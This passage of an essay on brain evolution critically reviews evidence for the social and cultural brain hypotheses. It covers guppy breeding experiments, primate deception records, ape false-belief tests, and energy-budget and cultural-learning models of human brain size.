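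Females from the large-brained lines did better on a learning task. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later found in *A larger brain confers a benefit* that large-brained males were quicker to learn the way through a maze to a female. But the large-brained lines also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, Bushwick reports in *Bigger Brains Come at a Cost*.

The guppies' loss of offspring is the clearest evidence in any species that a larger brain reduces reproduction, because the experimenters bred for larger brains and then counted the young. The expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts the guppies' smaller guts, although Navarrete and colleagues found no such trade-off across mammals. Leslie Aiello, who co-founded that hypothesis, told National Geographic, in *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies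 and wanted to see similar work in mammals.

The fish lived in tanks with regular meals, where cleverness had little chance to help them reproduce. We therefore can't conclude that larger brains lower reproduction overall in the wild. The experiment gives some evidence about C, the offspring forgone, but almost none about B, the offspring gained.

The design has other limits. The experiment had no unselected lines for comparison, so we can't tell whether the large-brained fish lost fertility or the small-brained ones gained it. With only six lines, the three large-brained ones would take the top three places in learning by chance one time in 20, even if breeding for brain size had no effect on learning. Selecting for one trait can also change others. Large-brained males had more developed sexual traits, so brain size may not explain every difference between the lines.

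Biologists have disputed the learning results too. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that they showed a learning advantage for larger brains, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test* later tested 96 female fish on a rule that was repeatedly reversed. Larger brains may therefore help with some kinds of learning and not others. Learning can also improve without an increase in brain size, as it did in mice that Polish researchers bred for high metabolism.

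In the guppy experiment, researchers selected fish for breeding by brain weight, so social life played no part in the selection. To test the social intelligence hypothesis directly, researchers would keep some lines in demanding company and others in simple company for many generations, let the fish breed as they liked, and measure whether the lines in demanding company evolved larger brains. Even a positive result would leave open whether the fish were modelling one another or just learning faster.

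### How far to trust the results

In *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024) pooled 584 effect sizes from 103 studies of animals in 17 taxonomic orders, using four meta-analyses. They found support for the hypothesis in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development. The effects did not differ significantly between studies of brains and studies of performance, between group size and other measures of social life, or between captive and wild animals.

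This makes it unlikely that the link between group size and cognition is peculiar to magpies or monkeys. But pooling correlations only makes the estimate more precise and doesn't show what causes the link. If large groups tend to live where food is better, the pooled correlation will reflect that too. Most of the performance tests measure learning and memory, so the pooled result is mainly evidence about general ability and provides little evidence about modelling others.

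Speechley's meta-analysis also has the weaknesses of the studies it combines. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues examined 28 papers that report meta-analyses of animal cognition, including Speechley's. They took the average effect in each meta-analysis as the true one and calculated how well studies could detect it, then repeated the calculation after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave out null ones. The usual signs of this bias are larger effects in small studies than in big ones, and in early studies than in later ones.

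| | Single studies | Single studies, corrected | Meta-analyses | Meta-analyses, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting the effect | 17% | 9% | 82% | 45% |
| Exaggeration in significant results | 2.9 times | 7.8 times | 1.1 times | 2.0 times |
| Chance that a significant result points the wrong way | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.06% | 1.2% |

After the correction, 18 of the 31 statistically significant average effects were no longer significant. These figures cover topics from stress in rats to pesticides in bees, so we can't tell from them whether the social intelligence results would hold up. The correction may also be too strong. It estimates what a study with no sampling error would find, and that estimate is unreliable when nearly all the studies are small. Small studies can also have larger effects for legitimate reasons, since a researcher who expects a strong effect needs fewer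 animals. But even without the correction, a typical study had only about a one in six chance of detecting the effect it was looking for.

The magpie study is small enough that it may exaggerate the link between test scores and breeding success. With 22 females, a correlation has to be above about 0.42 to pass the usual 5% significance test. If the true correlation were 0.15, which would still be enough for selection to work on if cleverness were heritable, most studies of this size would find no significant link, and any that did would overstate it almost threefold or more. Ashton's team may have measured the correlation accurately, but nobody can tell until someone follows many more females, preferably in another population.

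## Do larger-brained animals model other minds?

If large brains evolved because they helped animals model one another, animals with more brain tissue should be better at predicting their companions, and they should use the extra tissue to do it. Few studies test this, because the task must be one that animals with very different hands and habits can all attempt, and it must reward them for predicting another individual. Learning which lid hides the cheese, for example, doesn't require a magpie to predict what any other magpie will do.

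### Records of deception

Deceiving a companion seems to require predicting it. Byrne and Whiten once watched a baboon flee an aggressive rival, then stop and stare at the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator. The rival stopped to look too and never resumed the chase, but the observers saw nothing there. Whiten and Byrne (1988), in *Tactical deception in primates*, call this tactical deception, in which an animal uses a normal act in an unusual context, so that a familiar companion misreads it and the deceiver benefits.

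Any one observer rarely sees deception, but a questionnaire sent to 115 primatologists produced 75 records of it. Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, used a later version of this catalogue to compare species, 18 of them according to Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004). After allowing for how much researchers had studied each species, they found more deception in species with a larger neocortex. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain made a significant difference. Byrne's explanation, in the University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* (2004), is that a deceiver has to learn quickly about many individuals, their kin and their past dealings, and the neocortex does most of this learning.

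The records are weak evidence. Thomas points out in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts* that the fleeing baboon may have seen something the observers missed, or mistaken a rock for a predator. Adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species doesn't correct for what they expected to see. Whiten and Byrne themselves asked whether chimpanzees are special or attract scientists keen to find cleverness.

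The link between deception and the neocortex may also depend on whether the analysis accounts for cooperation. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, updated the catalogue and compared 24 species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 for whether it forms coalitions, shares food and helps to care for others' young. Species with higher scores had more records of deception, and once the analysis included this score, the effect of the neocortex was no longer significant. In the data from free-ranging animals, though, its estimated effect was still positive and very imprecise (0.83, with a standard error of 0.63). A larger neocortex might also let a species cooperate in more ways, in which case controlling for cooperation would hide part of the neocortex's effect.

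Even when an animal deceives another, it may not be thinking about what its victim knows. Subordinate male macaques often mate out of sight of the top-ranking male, as if hiding. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) lists simpler explanations. Pairs may have learned that matings far from the top male provoke fewer attacks, or may follow the rule "avoid seeing him while mating". The team put opaque screens in the enclosures of four captive groups and recorded 965 sexual interactions. Only 14 took place near a screen, 6 on the side hidden from the top male and 8 on the side he could see. In the rhesus groups, pairs did move farther away from him than usual, but keeping a distance works without any idea of what he can see.

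### A guessing game for seven species

Devaine, San-Galli and colleagues (2017), in *Reading wild minds*, used a game instead of anecdotes to test 39 captive animals: ring-tailed lemurs, rhesus macaques, lion-tailed macaques, sooty mangabeys, orangutans, gorillas and chimpanzees. On each turn a familiar keeper hid a piece of fruit in one hand and a stone in the other, and the animal pointed at or touched a hand. If it chose correctly, it ate the fruit. If not, the keeper pretended to eat the fruit with exaggerated pleasure. A colleague typed each choice into a laptop, and one of three opponent programs decided where the fruit went next.

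- The biased opponent ignored the animal's choices and put the fruit in the same hand 65% of the time.
- The level-0 opponent tracked which hand the animal had been choosing and hid the fruit in the other one.
- The level-1 opponent assumed that the animal was tracking the fruit in the same way. It worked out which hand the animal would therefore expect and used the other one.

The animals did better than chance against the biased opponent and worse than chance against the other two. Their scores alone can't show how they were thinking, because an animal that tracks the fruit without modelling the keeper would get the same pattern of results as one that models the keeper but wrongly believes the keeper wants to help.

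The order of an animal's choices is more informative. Suppose the fruit has usually been in the right hand, but on the last turn the animal chose right and got the stone. An animal that repeats successes and abandons failures will switch to left, while a level-0 learner will stay with right because the fruit is usually there. Suppose instead that the fruit has usually been in the right hand while the animal has kept choosing left. Both learners will switch to right, but an animal that expects a friendly keeper to adjust to its choices will stay with left so that the keeper can learn to put the fruit there.

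Devaine and colleagues wrote ten such learning styles as mathematical models, each of which gives a probability for every choice an animal makes. Small differences in these probabilities multiply over a session. If one model gives each actual choice a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, a session of 60 choices is about 56,000 (1.2⁶⁰) times as likely under the first model as under the second. Four of the models ignored how the keeper might react to the animal, and six took it into account. For each animal, the team calculated the probability that its style was one of those six, then averaged the results by species.

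The averages ranged from 0.25 for mangabeys to 0.81 for chimpanzees. Across the seven species, they correlated at 0.75 with brain volume and −0.22 with group size. Using neocortex ratio instead of brain volume gave much the same result. The team concludes that sophisticated modelling of others depends mainly on general brain capacity and may be a by-product of selection for non-social abilities.

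This weakly supports the claim that larger-brained species do more social modelling. The p-value of 0.03 for brain volume is one-sided, so it counts only results in the expected direction. A two-sided test on the seven species gives about 0.05. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation with brain volume runs from about 0 to 0.96. The interval for group size is −0.83 to 0.64, so group size could still matter a good deal. The three great apes also have the three largest brains, so the effect of brain volume is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that apes share.

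The apes' style was also much simpler than full theory of mind. The best single description of the larger-brained species was "influence learning", in which an animal tracks what the keeper does and adjusts for how its own choices seem to affect the keeper, without considering what the keeper believes. In an earlier experiment by the same team, most people played at level 1 or 2 and beat the opponents that the apes lost to.

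Habit, a tendency to repeat the last choice whatever its result, may be an even simpler explanation. None of the four basic models includes it. Larger-brained species repeated their choices more, so their apparent trust in the keeper may have been habit. But the animals repeated their choices less against the level-0 opponent, which a fixed habit would not produce. Devaine and colleagues also acknowledge that an animal could in principle learn good replies from the pattern of past moves without modelling anyone. They think this unlikely because all seven species drew on about the same number of past turns but learned from them differently.

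Larger-brained species also won less fruit overall. Devaine and colleagues think the apes treated the game as cooperative because the keepers feed them every day. If so, modelling the keeper made them worse off. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that modelling others benefits an animal. A contest with a rival of the same species might have gone differently.

Scores on other tests do not rise steadily with brain size either. According to *The lemur baseline*, lemurs did as well as monkeys, and better than apes, on the theory-of-mind part of a standard set of tests.

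### Where apes expect a mistaken person to look

Psychologists regard understanding false beliefs as the clearest sign of theory of mind. In one test, a child sees Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, then sees Anne move the marble to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket is predicting her behaviour from a belief the child knows is false.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, adapted a wordless version of this test designed for infants. They tracked the eyes of 41 apes (chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans) as they watched videos. In one, a man sees someone in a King Kong suit hide in one of two haystacks. While the man is indoors fetching a stick, Kong runs away. The researchers recorded which haystack the ape looked at first when the man came back and walked towards the space between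 them.

In one version of the video, Kong switches haystacks while the man is watching. In the other, Kong switches after the man has left. An ape that expects the man to search Kong's last hiding place will be right only in the first version, and an ape that expects him to search the first hiding place will be right only in the second. To be right in both, an ape has to take into account what the man saw.

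The results were weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the haystack experiment, the apes tended to look first at the correct haystack, but the tendency was not significant. When the same apes watched the version they had not yet seen, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other (p = 0.28). The result was significant only for the two rounds combined (p = 0.039). A second experiment, in which Kong steals a stone and hides it under one of two boxes, gave a clearer result, with 17 first looks at the correct box and 5 at the other. In a third video, in which the man and Kong swapped roles, 28 of the 41 apes looked at neither place.

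The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that the man's bright green shirt might have reminded the apes of where the stone was when they last saw the shirt, without their thinking about the man at all. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) replaced the man with a green semicircle and Kong with a grey triangle. Of 43 apes, 14 looked first at the correct box, 8 looked at the other and 21 looked at neither. The team treats this as evidence against Heyes's explanation because the preference for the correct box was not significant. But 14 out of 22 is not significantly different from the original 17 out of 22 either, and apes may look less at moving shapes because they find shapes less interesting.

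The apes could also have followed a rule such as "people search where they last saw a thing", which the team does not rule out. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reports that apes behaved differently towards a person depending on whether that person's belief was true. This makes it less likely that the earlier result came only from how apes watch videos, but the same rule could explain this result too.

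None of these tests compares enough species to show whether understanding of false beliefs increases with brain size. Krupenye and colleagues found no consistent differences among their three species, and *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that macaques, whose brains are much smaller, have also passed a false-belief test.

### Self-control and brain volume

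The largest experimental comparison measured self-control rather than social modelling. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes this 2014 study, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In one, animals learned that food was always in the same place, then watched someone move it and had to resist searching the old place. The other was the clear cylinder task that Ashton's team used with magpies. Species with a larger absolute brain volume did better, and group size did not predict scores well. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* reports that, among primates, species with more varied diets also did better.

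Self-control is useful in social life, since a monkey that grabs food in front of a higher-ranking animal will lose it. But self-control is also useful for foraging, and the cylinder task may require very little of it. In *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018) gave the task to great tits, whose brains are 0.1% of the volume of a chimpanzee's. The birds succeeded 80% of the time, almost as often as apes. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, which is all the cylinder task tests, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

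### People with more friends

Researchers can test people's understanding of other minds much more directly, by asking them questions, and can scan their brains while they think about others. In one common task, volunteers watch two triangles move around a screen. *Gaze patterns and brain activations in humans and marmosets* describes how several brain areas, including parts of the frontal lobe and the superior temporal cortex, become more active when the triangles seem to coax or mock each other than when they drift at random. Captive macaques with more companions also had more grey matter in part of the superior temporal region.

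*An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* cites work by Joanne Powell, Dunbar and colleagues, who found that people with larger social networks tend to have a larger prefrontal cortex. They also tested how well people could follow stories about what characters think of one another's thoughts. They proposed that having more volume in part of the prefrontal cortex makes people better at this, which lets them keep more friends.

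This is the closest any study comes to linking brain tissue, social modelling and social life in the same individuals. The evidence is still correlational, and causation could run the other way, because people who see many friends get more practice, which may enlarge the region. Differences among living people also do not explain why the human brain became three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

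### How far simple rules can go

Social life may not require much modelling of other minds. In *Social brains, simple minds* (2007), the primatologists Louise Barrett, Peter Henzi and Drew Rendall argued that researchers tend to see monkey society as a version of their own, and so credit monkeys with human kinds of thought. They wanted researchers to look more at what animals can do by responding to one another's bodies and to their surroundings.

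A group of 40 monkeys contains 780 pairs, but if the group has a strict ranking from 1 to 40, a monkey that remembers the order can predict who will give way in every pair. Byrne thinks recognition, memory and quick learning are enough for most other social problems. The monkey can also respond directly to a rival's raised hair or tense posture. Devaine and colleagues note that fixed ranks and simple habits are enough for most social problems in most primate species.

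Animals with small brains can deceive too. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues count cleaner wrasses, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, among the animals that practise tactical deception, probably through trial and error. *Catch me if you can* describes wild mice whose dodging may also count as tactical deception. Monkeys sometimes fail to use information about others' knowledge when it would help. Vonk (2020) describes an experiment by Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth in which monkey mothers gave no more warnings to offspring that were unaware of a danger than to offspring that already knew about it.

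Byrne now doubts that Machiavellian intelligence explains which species understand other minds. The best evidence for that ability comes from great apes, crows and parrots, none of which live in especially large groups. Great apes stand out more for their skilled feeding techniques. Byrne suggests that apes which learned to break a companion's actions into steps to copy them could use the same skill to predict behaviour. In that case, selection for better feeding would have produced the ability, and its social uses would have been a by-product.

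The best reply is that tracking minds can be simpler than tracking behaviour. Whiten and Byrne quote David Premack and Guy Woodruff's remark that an ape must be a mentalist because "he is not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist". Suppose a monkey uses five cues to tell whether a rival is watching, such as the direction of its eyes, head and body, and has four possible responses, such as hiding food or staying still. Learning each combination of cue and response separately takes 5 × 4 = 20 links. If all five cues feed into a single internal state, roughly "he can see this", which controls all four responses, the monkey needs only 5 + 4 = 9 links. The saving grows with the number of cues, so an animal with a complicated social life may do better to represent what others see.

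The possibility that simple rules explain animals' social behaviour is a serious objection to the claim that large brains evolved for theory of mind. It is a weaker objection to the social brain hypothesis, because recognising individuals and remembering their histories also takes brain tissue. An animal that uses this recognition and memory to predict what a particular companion will do is also modelling that companion.

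### Telling mind-reading from behaviour-reading

Most tests have the same weakness as the lemur test with the watched plate, in which an animal would behave the same way whether it was reading the person's mind or reacting to the person's face. To tell the two apart, researchers need a situation in which the animal has never seen how others behave but can work out what they would see or know.

*Great apes use self experience to anticipate* (Kano, 2019) did this with a new kind of barrier. Apes first looked at things from behind the barrier, which was opaque for some and see-through for others but looked the same from a distance. They then watched a video in which a man stood behind such a barrier while someone moved an object. Only the apes whose own barrier had been opaque expected the man to search in the wrong place. Both groups saw the same video, so the man's behaviour could not explain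 the difference.

This is the best evidence so far that apes do more than read behaviour. But an ape might still be predicting the other's behaviour only from what it would do itself behind that barrier. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal can do this without assuming anything about the other's state of mind. To rule this out, researchers would need cases in which the other individual wants something different from the ape, so that an ape that relied on what it would do itself would predict wrongly.

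To test whether the extra brain tissue does the modelling, researchers would need to run the same experiment on many species with different brain sizes, along with an equally difficult version that involves no other individual. If larger-brained species did better at both by the same amount, the extra tissue probably improves learning in general. If they did better only when they had to predict another individual, that would be good evidence that the tissue does social modelling.

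## Reconstructing why the human brain grew

Experiments on living animals can't show why our ancestors' brains grew. The australopithecines, early relatives of ours, had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern human brains are roughly three times as large as theirs. This growth happened over the past four million years in one lineage, and its causes may differ from those that enlarged the brains of monkeys or whales.

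McElreath, in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, compares the problem with explaining the design of a racing car. An engineer would do best to calculate from physical laws which combination of features works best. Plotting engine size against the weight and shape of many cars would reveal little, because these features depend on one another. Biologists can similarly model how an animal gets and uses energy, enter the measured energy needs of its tissues, and calculate what brain and body would evolve. They can then compare the result with fossils and with the growth of real children. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that physicists used the same general strategy to discover the Higgs boson.

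### An animal as an energy budget

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a model of this kind. It contains only females, whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Most of its values for energy use come from measurements by Kuzawa and colleagues. A female first uses energy to maintain her existing tissue, and the rest goes into growth. Her genes determine how she divides the energy for growth among the three tissues at each age, and this division is what evolves. Her fertility depends on how much reproductive tissue she has, so energy she puts into her brain as a child has to bring in more energy later.

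It can do so because part of the brain's energy goes on learning and remembering skills, which the model counts in terabytes. A brain of 1.28 kilograms supports about 3.9 terabytes. A female uses her skills to obtain energy in four kinds of challenge:

- **Ecological:** she faces nature alone, for example when foraging.
- **Cooperative:** she and a partner of the same age face nature together.
- **Competition between individuals:** she competes for energy with another female of the same age.
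- **Competition between groups:** she and a partner compete with another pair.

Her chance of success is c/(c + d), where c is her competence, or her pair's, and d is the difficulty of the challenge. Competence rises with skill, and the same skills apply to all four challenges. The environment sets the difficulty of ecological and cooperative challenges. In contests, the difficulty is the rivals' competence, so it rises as they evolve.

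The researchers then looked for a growth plan that would last. They started with a population in which everyone followed one plan, calculated which plan would give a rare mutant the most offspring, and gave that plan to the whole population. They repeated this until no other plan would give a mutant more offspring than the one everyone followed.

### The best fit for *Homo sapiens*

González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixtures of challenges and compared the adults that evolved with real ones. The closest match to *Homo sapiens* came from about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. With this mixture, the model predicts an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, against about 1.31 in real women. It also gives roughly the right ages for childhood, adolescence and adulthood, but is less accurate about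 brain size in young children.

Other mixtures reproduce five more species of *Homo*. For example, a mixture of 80% ecological and 20% cooperative challenges reproduces Neanderthals. The model fits the small-brained *Homo naledi*, *Homo floresiensis* and *Australopithecus afarensis* less well.

In the model, ecological challenges alone produce a brain about the size of a Neanderthal's, around 1.44 kilograms, and adding the social challenges reduces it to the size of ours. The 60/30/10 result therefore doesn't mean that social life contributed 40% of the growth.

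### Why cooperation shrinks brains

In the version that best fits humans, a pair's combined skill is the geometric mean of the two partners' skills. If each partner has 4 units, the pair also has 4. If one of them doubles her skill to 8, the pair has √(8 × 4) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%, compared with 100% if she foraged alone. If she halves her skill to 2, the pair has √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8, a loss of 29% instead of 50%. Her brain tissue uses as much energy as it would if she foraged alone, but she gets less in return, so a smaller brain serves her better. The same is true of her partner, so both lines evolve smaller brains.

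González-Forero and Gardner cite the small-brained naked mole-rat as an example. Across mammals, though, species in which others help care for the young tend to have larger brains. González-Forero and Gardner argue that this case is different because such help ends when the young grow up, whereas in their model equals cooperate throughout life.

### Why contests can end in collapse

Contests in the model produce the ratchet that Humphrey described. Larger brains spread at first because females with them win more contests, but once every female has one, each again wins only half her contests.

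*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) lists values that produce human-sized brains in its model, and with these values contests between individuals can waste a lot of energy. A female with no skills succeeds in 47% of ecological challenges, and one with an adult's 3.9 terabytes of skill succeeds in 90%. Against an equally skilled rival, that adult succeeds in only 50%. The energy budget is proportional to the success rate, so if she lived by contests alone, she would have little more than half the energy of a lone forager of the same size.

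The brain and body sizes that evolve depend on the returns on learning, or how much each extra skill adds to the energy an individual obtains. When these returns diminish slowly, competition between individuals enlarges brains, but bodies are smaller than ours. When they diminish quickly, competition makes brains smaller.

If contests are frequent enough, the population may never settle on one way of dividing energy among brain, body and reproduction. In some runs, brain size rises and falls indefinitely. In others, it rises until rivals are so clever that growing a brain or a body is no longer worth the energy, and females put their energy into breeding early instead. Brain growth then stops entirely. No real ape could live like that, so we should read the collapse as a sign that large brains are no longer worth the energy they use.

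In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolve only when the returns on learning diminish slowly, so that a child keeps getting noticeably better at obtaining food as she learns. They suggest that culture could have this effect, since a child who can draw on the knowledge of a whole population always has something useful left to learn. But the model does not include culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative.

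### How much the fit proves

Nobody has measured how our ancestors divided their time among the four challenges, so González-Forero and Gardner searched for the shares that gave the right adult brain and body sizes. For each species they could adjust three shares, as well as the shape of the returns on learning and the way partners' skills combine, but they had only two numbers to match. A near-perfect fit is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The model fits some small-brained species poorly, though, so it cannot reproduce everything.

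The way the researchers chose the model's values may also favour ecological explanations. They could not measure some values, such as the energy needed to learn a skill, so they chose ones within reasonable ranges that made growth in the model match human growth when there were only ecological challenges. They then kept those values while they varied the social challenges. If they had chosen the values with social challenges present, the best mixture might have been different.

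They also discarded every run that did not settle on a stable plan. This is reasonable, since their method only works for stable plans, but an arms race might not settle. If human brains were still growing in such a race when our species appeared, the method could not have detected it.

The most serious objection is that skills in the model only bring in energy, and every female has the same chance of surviving. The model therefore leaves out Dunbar's main benefit, that a cohesive group protects its members from predators. It also gives clever animals no way to win mates or keep allies. Muthukrishna and colleagues, whose own model appears below, cite a simulation by Gavrilets and Vose in which males compete for females and larger brains do evolve.

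The social challenges are also very simple. Partners and rivals are always the same age, the mixture of challenges stays the same throughout life, and a female has no reason to remember who helped her last time. Only each side's skill level matters, so there is no benefit in predicting what a particular companion will do. The model therefore tests whether contests over food enlarge brains, which is only part of the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

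McElreath adds that some predictions are sensitive to details, such as exactly how skill affects reproduction, and that there are few data on how people's skills grow with age. González-Forero and Gardner could compare their predicted skill curve only with the ages at which Tsimane women, who farm and forage in Bolivia, say they learned to produce food. McElreath also notes that a model built to explain human brain size has no clear implications for other species. He still thinks the method is an advance, because a model that predicts brain weight in kilograms is easy to prove wrong.

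When people compete for food and everyone's skill rises together, nobody gets more energy from the contests. This result depends much less on the fitted values. Anyone who thinks rivalry over food enlarged human brains therefore has to explain what benefit continued to outweigh the energy the extra brain tissue used.

### Brain size as a by-product

The 2018 method finds only the end point of evolution. González-Forero's 2024 version tracks how brain size changes along the way, as successive mutations spread through the population, and a run takes minutes instead of days. It starts from females with australopithecine-like brains and bodies, then switches the challenges and the returns on learning to values that fit a later species. With the values for *Homo sapiens*, adult brains evolve from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

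This version also separates the traits that selection favours directly from those that change along with them. In the model, fertility depends only on a female's mature ovarian follicles, the sacs in which eggs ripen, and survival is the same for everyone. Two females with equal follicles therefore have equal prospects, whatever their brain size. Brains still evolve to be larger because mutations that enlarge the brain tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. A larger brain holds more skills, which bring in more energy, some of which goes into follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for a by-product of selection for something else.

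This result is less surprising than it sounds, because by the same reasoning a hawk's sharp eyesight is a by-product if it helps the hawk to breed only by helping it to catch more food. The benefit B(s) of a larger brain includes any offspring that come from extra food, so a larger brain can increase reproduction overall, despite the energy it uses, and still be a by-product in this sense. The result also follows from the model's assumptions. If skills helped females to survive, selection would act directly on those skills, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles say that a future version could include that effect.

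In the model, the mixture of challenges that fits *Homo sapiens* produces human-sized brains only if the ancestors already had large bodies. Otherwise, brain size can collapse. With ecological challenges alone, large brains evolve even from small-bodied ancestors.

Evolution can also fail to reach the best brain size. Once brains reach human size, females with slightly smaller ones would have slightly more offspring, but such brains do not evolve. This is because genes control how a female divides her energy at each age, and no available change in that division gives her both a smaller brain and more offspring.

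As independent support, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite genetic links between the brain and reproduction, such as a large overlap between the genes active in the brain and in the testis. This is weak evidence for their model, in which food links brains to fertility, because genes often have several functions and an overlap could arise without any such link. González-Forero writes that the model illustrates why human brain size could have evolved but has not established why it did.

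### Checking the model against fossils

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the predicted histories of six species with the fossil record. They assumed that each step in the model takes 11,500 years, a rough estimate of how long a mutation needs to spread through a population. The *Homo sapiens* run takes roughly 250 steps, or about 2.9 million years, which is close to the age of the genus *Homo*, about 2.8 million years. The other runs fit less well.

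| Species | Brain size in the model | Brain size in the record |
|---|---|---|
| *H. sapiens* | Shrinks by about 20 g, starting about 180,000 years ago | Shrinks by more, within the last 10,000 years |
| *H. neanderthalensis* | Reaches its final size within about 1.1 million years | Still growing after 400,000 years ago |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | Reaches its final size within about 1.1 million years | Reaches its typical size only about 600,000 years ago |
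| *H. erectus* | Jumps from about 700 g to 1,000 g, then levels off | Increases more slowly |
| *H. ergaster* | Swings between 750 g and over 1,000 g before settling | Settled value fits, but the swings are unrealistic |
| *H. habilis* | Swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling | Ranges from about 500 to 800 cm³ |

Changing the estimated length of a step would not fix this. Neanderthals reached their largest brain sizes less than 100,000 years ago, so the model's 100 steps would have to cover about 2.7 million years. At that rate, the *Homo sapiens* run would cover almost 7 million years, far longer than the genus has existed.

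The swings probably come from the way González-Forero starts each run, with a sudden switch in conditions that changes brains and bodies at once, before any genes have evolved. Real conditions may have changed more gradually, and real animals probably respond less strongly. But the early jump followed by a plateau is a more basic problem. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, 2024) analysed the whole fossil record of human relatives and found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in more recent ones. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports that brain size relative to body size grew faster over time.

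The model's predictions about how children grow are harder to check. It correctly predicts that larger-brained species take longer to reach adult brain size, from two or three years in *Homo habilis* to more than twelve in modern humans. It also predicts growth spurts in the brain, including one just before adolescence, that do not appear in averaged human data. Averages could hide spurts that happen at different ages in different children, so researchers would have to follow individual children to find out.

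The fitted time budgets also imply, oddly, that early species of *Homo* obtained most of their food by cooperating and later ones mostly by working alone. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that this seems to conflict with what we know of chimpanzees, whose cooperation in getting food varies between populations. It is also somewhat at odds with the idea that later humans were unusually cooperative, though in the model *Homo sapiens* cooperates twice as much as Neanderthals.

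### Brains for storing knowledge

The cultural brain hypothesis offers a reason why returns on learning might diminish slowly. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated it in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. They assumed that larger brains are a biological burden but can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps an animal survive or have more offspring. The knowledge can be about anything, from finding water to deceiving a rival.

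Each simulation begins with 50 groups of ten animals. A young animal learns either by itself or from its parent, and may learn more later, by itself or from other adults. Some animals then move to another group, and each one survives or dies. For an animal with brain size b and knowledge a, the chance of dying is

(b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival, as it might in a habitat with plenty of food for an animal that knows how to get it. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If its brain is full, the chance falls to about 9% when λ is 1 and about 3% when λ is 2. An empty brain is all cost, so a larger brain can evolve only if there is enough knowledge to fill it.

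Muthukrishna and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 generations under many different conditions. Three patterns, or regimes, emerged:

- **Learning alone.** Most simulated species relied on their own discoveries. Some still evolved large brains, which is the prediction that Basava and colleagues later tested on octopuses and squid.
- **Some learning from others.** A few species mixed the two, as capuchins and chimpanzees do.
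- **Learning almost entirely from others.** Under narrow conditions, knowledge built up over generations until no individual was likely to discover as much in a lifetime. More knowledge favoured larger brains, which could store still more. The team proposes that this happened in human evolution.

The human regime needs very accurate copying, because errors destroy knowledge as it passes between generations. Copying had to be almost perfect when a simulation began with animals that learned alone, but about 85% accuracy could be enough when it began with animals that already learned from others. It also helps if knowledge greatly improves survival and if the ancestors were good at learning alone, since otherwise there is little worth copying.

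Intense competition to breed makes the human regime less likely. When the most knowledgeable animals have nearly all the offspring, brains grow quickly at first, but the population soon loses the variation it needs to start learning from others. Many of these populations die out.

The simulation gives another explanation for Dunbar's main evidence. Among simulated species that learn mostly from others, the correlation between brain size and group size is 0.72, compared with 0.42 among those that learn mostly alone. One study of real primates estimated it at between 0.48 and 0.61. Nothing in the simulation makes large groups harder to live in. Larger brains hold more knowledge, more knowledge lets more animals find enough food, and larger groups contain more knowledge to learn. The correlation can therefore appear even if no animal predicts what another will do.

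This shows only that the explanation is possible. Muthukrishna and colleagues chose which conditions to simulate, so the strength of the correlations depends partly on their choices. Some simulated correlations also match the real ones poorly. Among simulated species that learn mostly from others, the correlation between brain size and length of youth is 0.17, compared with 0.61 in real primates, although the two measures of youth differ slightly. Brain size in the simulation also has no real units, so it can't be tested against the weight of a human brain, as it can in González-Forero and Gardner's model.

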